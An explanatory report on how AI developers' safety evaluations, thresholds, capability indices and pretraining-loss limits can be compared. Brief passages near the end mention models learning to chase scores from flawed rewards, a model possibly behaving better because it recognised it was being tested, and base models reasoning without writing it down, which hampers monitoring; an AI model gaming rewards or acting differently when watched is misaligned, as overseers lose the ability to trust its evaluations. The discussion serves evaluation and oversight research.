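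The teams deliberately varied their prompts on a reading test called SQuAD2.0. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text, which tests whether the model makes something up. The British team gave basic instructions and scored the model at 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. Each score correctly describes the same model with a different amount of help, so debugging can't remove the differences. The teams have to agree on how much help to give the model, or report the whole range of scores.

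### Judges and broken machines

In 2025 the network tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to complete multi-step tasks. Singapore led one part of the exercise, which tested whether agents would assist fraud or leak private information. Two models attempted the tasks, two other models judged whether they had behaved safely, and human annotators then judged the same behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that one judge model disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than the humans.

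*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a disagreement as a case where either the annotator or the judge model recorded a pass and the other recorded a fail. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel in an average score, so a 23% disagreement rate doesn't put the score off by 23 points. But the annotators could consult the judge models' verdicts as they worked, and they might have disagreed more often without them.

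In the British-led part of the exercise, which used hacking challenges, the agents ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have made the agents look less capable than they were. A developer's model could therefore appear safer than a competitor's because its test environment was buggy.

The testers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. Running both at the same high temperature would have disadvantaged the first, so standardising a setting doesn't always make a comparison fairer.

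### What a common protocol has to fix

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, turns lessons like these into guidance for outside evaluators. It builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary and invited comments on it until the end of March 2026. The network's guidance and the NIST draft mainly concern tests that a program or another model can grade.

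A protocol starts by defining the quantity to be measured, because two tests with the same name can measure different things. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question and reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1. The organisation that wrote the test later ran a harder version, in which models had to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The harder version showed a large improvement where OpenAI's had shown none, although some of the questions also differed.

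The protocol must then identify the exact model. Companies that host a model may run it at lower numerical precision or let it read less text at once, which can weaken it. Safeguards matter even more, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on them even if it knows the answers. The network therefore asks evaluators to record the host, the version and whether safeguards were on.

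Elicitation needs its own rules, because adjusting prompts on the same questions used for the final score can inflate that score. The network recommends keeping a few questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and the other 20% to 30% for the final score. Using fewer questions for the final score makes it less precise. On a 100-question test, perhaps 25 questions would remain, and a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a large test can reserve more questions for the final score.

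An agent with internet access may look up the answers, so the network advises turning access off unless the task needs it. UK AISI suggests setting the token limit above the point where more tokens stop helping. In the 2025 exercise, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. More capable models may make better use of extra tokens, so evaluators need to recheck the limit for each new generation.

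The number of attempts can change a score more than any of these. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once 41% of the time in five attempts and 65% of the time in ten. Two developers could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for equally capable models if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. A common protocol has to choose the number of attempts, *k*, according to the threat. An attacker who can easily check each result can make many more attempts than one who has to grow a culture for weeks to test the model's advice.

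Even if developers all use the same *k*, two models with equal scores may score differently when given more attempts. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the tasks, and another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50% on a single attempt, but with five attempts the first still solves 50% and the second about 97%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft mostly discusses them as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times. A body that pools results would find the success rate on each task more useful than the average, because it could then work out the score for any number of attempts.

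When a judge model grades the answers, the network recommends checking its verdicts against human ones on a representative sample, and keeping logs of both the judge's work and the tested model's. Somebody else can then use the logs to grade the same answers again later, which takes far fewer resources than repeating the test.

Finally, a score needs a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. NIST's statistics report, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. A shared risk profile usually needs the second, because attackers won't restrict themselves to the questions in the test.

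### Why grading should be uniform and elicitation sometimes shouldn't

The network says that grading should always be comparable, but that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. There is no good reason for two developers to grade identical answers differently, because the gap in their results would not reflect any difference between their models.

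Elicitation affects a model's answers, and a prompt written for one model may confuse another. The second model's low score then reflects how badly the prompt suits it. Giving every model the same instructions might be acceptable when choosing one for an office, but an assessment of misuse risk should adapt the prompts to each model, because a determined attacker will do the same with whatever model is available.

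If each developer simply does its best, some will try harder than others, which was one possible reason for the gap between developers B and D in the earlier example. One answer is to let the prompts vary but give each developer the same staff time, number of tuning rounds and token budget. Each would also run its model once under fixed common settings. If B's model came out ahead of D's in both runs, extra effort would be an unlikely explanation. If it led only after tuning, someone should compare how the two companies tuned their models.

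### Different thresholds for the same danger

Even if developers' scores were comparable, their conclusions would not be, because developers draw the line between acceptable and dangerous in different places. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. Nine of the policies define capability thresholds. The table compares one biological or chemical threshold from each of five developers.

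| Developer | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | None |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
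| Microsoft | Someone of medium skill (or an expert, for a novel threat) | Develop and deliver a known threat | None |
| Magic | A non-expert (or an expert, for a novel threat) | Synthesise a viable pandemic agent | None |

Suppose a model could guide a science graduate through producing a known toxin, but gave no useful help with releasing it. It might well cross OpenAI's threshold, which mentions only creation. Anthropic's threshold also requires deployment, so the model could fall below it. The model would not reach Magic's threshold for non-experts, because a toxin can't cause a pandemic. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm to expect, which a capability test can't establish.

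The baseline matters more as time passes. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, so its threshold keeps roughly the same meaning each year. A developer that compares its model with what is publicly available at the time, including competitors' models, could find "little additional risk" every year while the total risk kept rising. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could collectively weaken standards.

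Policies also differ in which dangers they cover. METR reports that G42, an Abu Dhabi company, monitors biological and cyber threats, while Google DeepMind also monitors manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. A developer may also set a threshold for a danger without testing for it. Anthropic's threshold covered chemical weapons, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the company's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included none for chemical risk.

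The documents on common protocols can do little about these differences. The network's guidance covers neither the interpretation of results nor human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. Yet most of the thresholds in the table are about uplift. The best guidance on comparability therefore covers the easier tests, and developers still have to use those results to argue whether a model has reached the thresholds in their own policies.

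### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, tries to compare the policies themselves. In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers scored twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each score was 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, with firm commitments earning more than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two more checked them for consistency.

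Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new research. The gap between the best available practices and the median company was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and anyone pooling the companies' conclusions would need that definition most.

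These scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company with a vague policy will score lower than a careless one with a detailed policy. Companies can also break their promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the report on evaluation results that its policy had promised. The researchers checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to be useful. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's policy, which came third.

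The ranking also depends on the choice of criteria. Meta finished a point above Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, another scoring project that also counted things such as published safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Scores on each criterion move in steps of up to 25 points, and the researchers call the boundaries between steps a matter of judgement, so a one-point lead means very little. The finding that every company falls far below its competitors' combined best is much more reliable. Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the scoring ended.

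### Templates for reporting

If developers won't all run the same tests, they can at least report the same facts about the ones they run. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard applies to question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test with excellent documentation would pass.

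The STREAM checklist has six parts. A developer explains which threat the test relates to and what score would raise or remove concern, and gives a sample question. It describes how it built and graded the test. It names the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. It reports the results with their uncertainty and the number of runs. It gives a human score for comparison, or explains why none is suitable. Finally, it states its conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it.

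Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taken together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, but individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. No report gave full details of its elicitation or stated what would have disproved its conclusion. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

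A fixed template makes gaps like these easy to see, and a body that pools results could refuse an incomplete entry or mark it as uncertain. Network members and AI companies discussed templates at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they found templates useful but could not agree on how flexible to make them. ISED warns that rigid rules invite gaming. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the few settings that change scores the most, such as number of attempts, token limit, safeguards and grading method, and leave the rest to the evaluator.

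### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers reporting and also sets a quality standard for evaluations, under which a rigorous evaluation must have three properties. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible within the test setting, which requires, for example, large enough samples and no test questions in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

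A developer can meet all three requirements and still produce a result that can't be compared with another developer's, because the Code doesn't make developers measure the same thing. It does make each developer's evaluation sounder, which comparison also needs. The scores of 73.3 and 82.7 on the reading test might both have qualified. Each could be accurate for its setting, reproducible by anyone with the right prompts, and a fair guide to a different kind of user.

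The Code's rule on elicitation comes closer to a common standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods and to match what potential misusers could achieve. But two developers may imagine very different misusers. The Code is much more precise about the outside attackers who might target a developer's systems, describing them as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of the people who might misuse a model would give every developer the same target for elicitation.

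The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The Code also allows quicker checks during a model's development that need not meet the full standard. In the Code's text, published online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but are not required to share them. Developers can show that their evaluations are reproducible by giving the Commission's AI Office their test data, code and elicitation techniques. If several did, the office could run one developer's test on another's model, which readers of their public reports cannot do.

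### How much to publish

The 2024 mathematics test is a good argument for publishing everything. The institutes found the cause of their disagreement only because they shared code and logs, which a reader with just the three scores would not have. McCaslin and colleagues add that companies in other industries have used flawed or selective evidence to defend their products. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx.

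Publishing a safety evaluation can be dangerous. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains questions about building weapons, with correct answers, and methods for getting past a model's safeguards are also instructions for misusing it. Publication can also ruin the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. ISED thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this problem substantially.

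Several proposals deal with this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, also has three levels. The public would get the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks would also see full threat models and detailed methods, while specific weaknesses and private datasets would be disclosed only privately. Under STREAM, a developer that leaves out hazardous details gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in its report. Confidence in such a statement should depend on what the independent party had access to and what it checked.

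The proposals disagree about whether to publish the details that matter most for comparison. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe elicitation publicly unless doing so is hazardous, while the Forum would keep detailed evaluation methods within trusted networks by default. The stricter default seems hard to justify for ordinary settings. Token limits, parsing rules, the number of attempts and the model version helped explain several of the differences described above, and publishing them would not help anyone make a weapon. Developers could publish these settings for every test, even one whose questions stay secret. Prompts that defeat safeguards are hazardous to publish, so the public will have to rely on someone else to check those.

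Developers' models can also be compared on secret questions if one body holds the questions and tests every model. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that scores models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that interpret images as well as text. A similar programme for biological risks would need much tighter security, and developers would have to let the examiner use versions of their models without safeguards. But a test such as Anthropic's 33 private questions on bioweapons, which is now used to score one company's models, could then produce comparable scores for every developer's models.

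## Putting results from different tests on one scale

Until one body can ask every developer's models the same questions, anyone who pools results has to start with tests the developers chose themselves. They can sometimes convert a score from one test into the units of another, depending on what kind of number the score is and whether the two tests have anything in common that could link them.

### What rankings, intervals and probabilities permit

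A ranking gives only an order. Suppose developer A ranks its three models by how much they would help a hacker, and developer B does the same for three of its own. Nobody can merge the two lists into a ranking of all six, because A's most dangerous model may be less dangerous than B's least dangerous one. A ranking also doesn't show whether the gap between first and second place is large or small, so averaging ranks assumes equal gaps that nobody measured. Labels such as "low" and "moderate" have the same limits.

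On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the gap between 10 and 20 degrees is as large as the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. If an index of AI capability works this way, a reader can compare how much A's and B's models improved this year, but can't say that a model at 180 is 20% more capable than one at 150.

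The equal steps may come from the statistics used to build the scale. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares capability indices to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

Probabilities allow more arithmetic than the other scales. Zero means that the event can't happen, 2% is twice 1%, and an analyst can multiply either figure by the number of deaths the event would cause. Test scores can also be percentages, but a model that answers 75% of virology questions correctly doesn't have a 75% chance of doing anything in particular outside the test. Linking two tests therefore lets an analyst compare the models' capability, but not their risk.

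### Linking two tests through an anchor

Suppose companies A and B have each tested their own model's biological knowledge with a private test. A's model scores 75% and B's scores 60%, but we can't tell from this which model is stronger, because B's test may be harder. Both companies then run the same older, publicly downloadable model on their tests as an anchor. It scores 60% on A's test and 40% on B's, so B's test is harder, at least for that model.

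A's model scores 15 percentage points above the reference, and B's scores 20 points above. But the same gain in percentage points removes a larger share of a model's errors when its starting score is higher. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Statisticians therefore usually convert the scores to odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones.

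On A's test, the reference model's odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and those of A's model are 75/25, or 3, which is twice as high. On B's test, the reference model's odds are 40/60 and those of B's model are 60/40, which is 2.25 times as high. Taking natural logarithms turns these ratios into distances on the log-odds scale. A's model is ln 2, or 0.69, above the reference model, and B's is ln 2.25, or 0.81, above it. B's model is therefore stronger, even though it scored 60% on its test and A's scored 75% on its own. By the same arithmetic, B's model would score about 77% on A's test, and A's would score about 57% on B's.

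Each organisation can keep its test questions secret and submit only the distance between its own model and the reference model. Using a shared reference model also cancels out some differences in test settings. If organisation A sets a tight token limit that hurts both models equally, the distance between them stays the same. But if A spends weeks tuning prompts for its own model and runs the reference model carelessly, the comparison will exaggerate its model's lead.

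The method also assumes that the two tests have equal slopes, meaning their scores rise equally sharply with ability. When all the questions on a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability turns many wrong answers into right ones, so the slope is steep. A test that mixes easy and hard questions has a gentler slope. If B's test were only 17% steeper than A's, the two models would tie. If it were twice as steep, the lead of B's model would shrink from 0.81 to 0.41, and A's model would be clearly ahead.

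The analyst needs at least two reference models to detect that the tests have different slopes. Suppose the second one scores 80% on A's test. If the slopes are equal, it should score about 64% on B's. If it scores 83% instead, B's test is about twice as steep, and the analyst can correct for that.

The assumption that both tests measure one underlying ability is harder to check. If A's test covers the theory of viruses and B's covers faults in laboratory procedures, a reference model that does well on theory but poorly on practice will make A's model look too weak and B's too strong. Leaked questions have a similar effect. If the reference model was trained on some of A's questions and would otherwise have scored only 50%, the true lead of A's model is 1.10, and the order reverses again.

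The difference of 0.12 between the two models is also well within its margin of error, which is about 0.83 either way with 100 independent questions in each test. The companies would need roughly 5,000 questions per test to establish a lead that small. A link with one anchor and two ordinary tests can reveal a large gap between two models, but it's far too imprecise to rank models that are close.

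### Linking many benchmarks at once

With enough overlapping results, the links between tests don't have to depend on one or two anchors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 public benchmarks on one scale. Its method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different exams. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors, and the other three are at the research organisation Epoch AI.

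The model predicts each score from three numbers:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

*C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the score rises from 0% to 100% along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Converting a score to log-odds gives *α* × (*C* − *D*). Subtracting the reference model's log-odds on the same test removes *D* and leaves *α* times the difference in capability. The example with A and B is therefore a small case of the same statistical model, with *α* set to 1 for both tests.

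Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Some came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings, and others from outside sources, which often don't. They dropped every AI model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since those models would do little to link the tests. They then set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, and a computer took a few seconds to adjust these values to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

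The data alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would halving both and doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but only the differences between these figures are meaningful.

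The ranking broadly matched users' experience of the models, but this is a weak check because users' opinions partly come from the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also compared the scale with time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested it on the rest. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. On the fitted line, the small gap between o3 and GPT-5 corresponds to about a 1.7-fold difference in time horizon.

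The model predicted individual scores reasonably well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but some of its errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies specialise in different things, which a single capability score can't show.

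For an assessment of danger, such exceptions may matter more than the index. A pooled assessment should identify a model that has average general ability but is excellent at virology, and a general index would hide that strength. The scale is also unreliable at both ends. At the top, few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. At the bottom, multiple-choice tests are a problem because random guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, while the formula assumes a floor of 0%.

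Epoch AI applies the method to new results in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses different units. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an ECI of 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so two models a few points apart may well be equally capable.

### OpenAI's proposal to compare developers by loss

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a shared measure that needs no test questions. An AI company first trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then uses other methods, especially reinforcement learning, to turn the resulting base model into a useful assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text that the company kept out of its training data. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

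loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on a held-out part of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in OpenAI's mathematics tests. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

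That last point is the best argument for the proposal. A benchmark measures only the abilities that somebody thought to test, and it stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Loss should stay informative for longer, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

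OpenAI itself lists four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Companies train and test on different text from one another, which makes their figures hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since some text is unpredictable even in principle, and as models approach that minimum, small reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

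### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied with its own figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), compares loss with AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The values in the table are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply. The two companies' losses are in different units.

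| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed, because the improvement came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

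The table supports this, with some reservations about the index. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions, so the three-point lead of Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra means little. This difference in testing can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which are both OpenAI models. These cases are also consistent with Pachocki's argument that loss tracks abilities which later training can bring out, since GPT-4.5 may have had more potential than o3 but less training to use it. Regulators need the index to know what a finished model can do today, but they have a reason to watch loss if they want a warning before the next stage of training.

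Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse to stay under a limit. A developer could change how training ends, add another training objective, or format the held-out text in a way that the base model handles badly. None of these changes has to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a capability index, by contrast, would require either a worse product or a lie. This overstates the contrast a little, because a developer could also run the index's tests with poor prompts or too few tokens while its staff used the same model at full capability. An outside evaluator would therefore have to check whichever measure is used.

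The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining might push developers towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan cites automated audits for misaligned behaviour, in which a lower score is better. Four models with similar later training scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest base model to the largest. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.

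OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that the plan also includes external auditors inside the companies and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor. Both companies want shared limits, and Pachocki had already asked for other measurements alongside loss, so they differ mainly on how much to rely on loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) makes the dispute sound bigger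 than it is by summing up Kaplan's answer as saying that OpenAI's brake "would not work".

### Levels, trends and private data

The shapes of the two loss curves can be compared, but their levels can't. Faisal reports Kaplan's explanation that each company uses its own data and units. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's data, while an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's. Comparing these numbers directly would make Claude 1 look like by far the better predictor, even though it is more than three years older.

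Part of the difference may come from how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page of text equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the page into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the results still wouldn't be comparable if one company tested on code and the other on novels.

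Percentage changes don't depend on the units, but their meaning depends on the lowest possible loss on each test, which is unknown. OpenAI's loss fell by 26% from GPT-3.5 to its unreleased model, and Anthropic's fell by 28% from Claude 1 to its own unreleased model. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60 on OpenAI's code and 0.05 on Anthropic's data, OpenAI would have achieved two thirds of the possible improvement and Anthropic only one third. Some other values would reverse the order.

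Changes in the rate of progress are safer to compare. Dividing a company's recent rate of improvement by its earlier rate cancels both the units and the floor, provided that progress on one company's data is roughly proportional to progress on the other's. Cotra and Denain (2026) found, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The figures in 机器之心 imply that Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026 if its unreleased models are included. Both companies sped up, but OpenAI apparently sped up more. The periods don't match exactly, and each recent rate is based on only a few models.

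Trends in a single company's results can also be wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI split text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, although thezvi doubts it.

Whether an acceleration appears can depend on the measure used. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable speed-up in the capability index when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found no acceleration on one of its four measures,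 an index based on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies hadn't aimed much of their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may explain the result. Agreement between measures isn't conclusive, because two indices that use similar benchmarks can share a distortion.

Companies could make their results comparable without publishing their private text if each reported the losses of the same two downloadable reference models on its own data. Suppose the reference models' losses are 1.00 and 0.90 at A, whose own model has a loss of 0.80, and 0.32 and 0.29 at B, whose own model has a loss of 0.26. Each company's model is then ahead of the weaker reference model by twice the gap between the two references, so the companies' models are about equal. This works like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius using the freezing and boiling points of water.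 The method would fail if the companies' texts called for different knowledge, or if one reference model had trained on text like A's. Both problems are likely when the text is private company code.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has none of these problems with units, because it has a real zero and 2 × 10²⁶ operations is twice 10²⁶ at any company. But it is no longer a good guide to capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and some of them were among the most capable models in the world. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic now favours a threshold ten times lower. Even a lower threshold would need revision as algorithms improve.

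### Measuring how companies work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes measures that describe AI companies rather than their models. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

To measure AI's role in its research, Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the measured work had reached AL5.

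The levels are a ranking, so averaging them would make no sense, but the share of work at each level is a proper percentage. The meaning of that percentage depends on how a company divides and weighs its work. If AI writes a hundred small programs and a person makes the one decision about what to train next, AI leads 99% of the tasks but perhaps much less of the work that matters. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic believes any leading developer could produce the same index from its own data, with a third party to validate it. The third party would have to check that companies divide their work in the same way and that each has counted correctly.

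The compute figures depend just as much on definitions. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. A rival might report 10% because it devotes a larger share to safety, or because it counts the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The percentage also doesn't show the amount of computing power, and 6% of a very large total can support more safety research than 10% of a small one.

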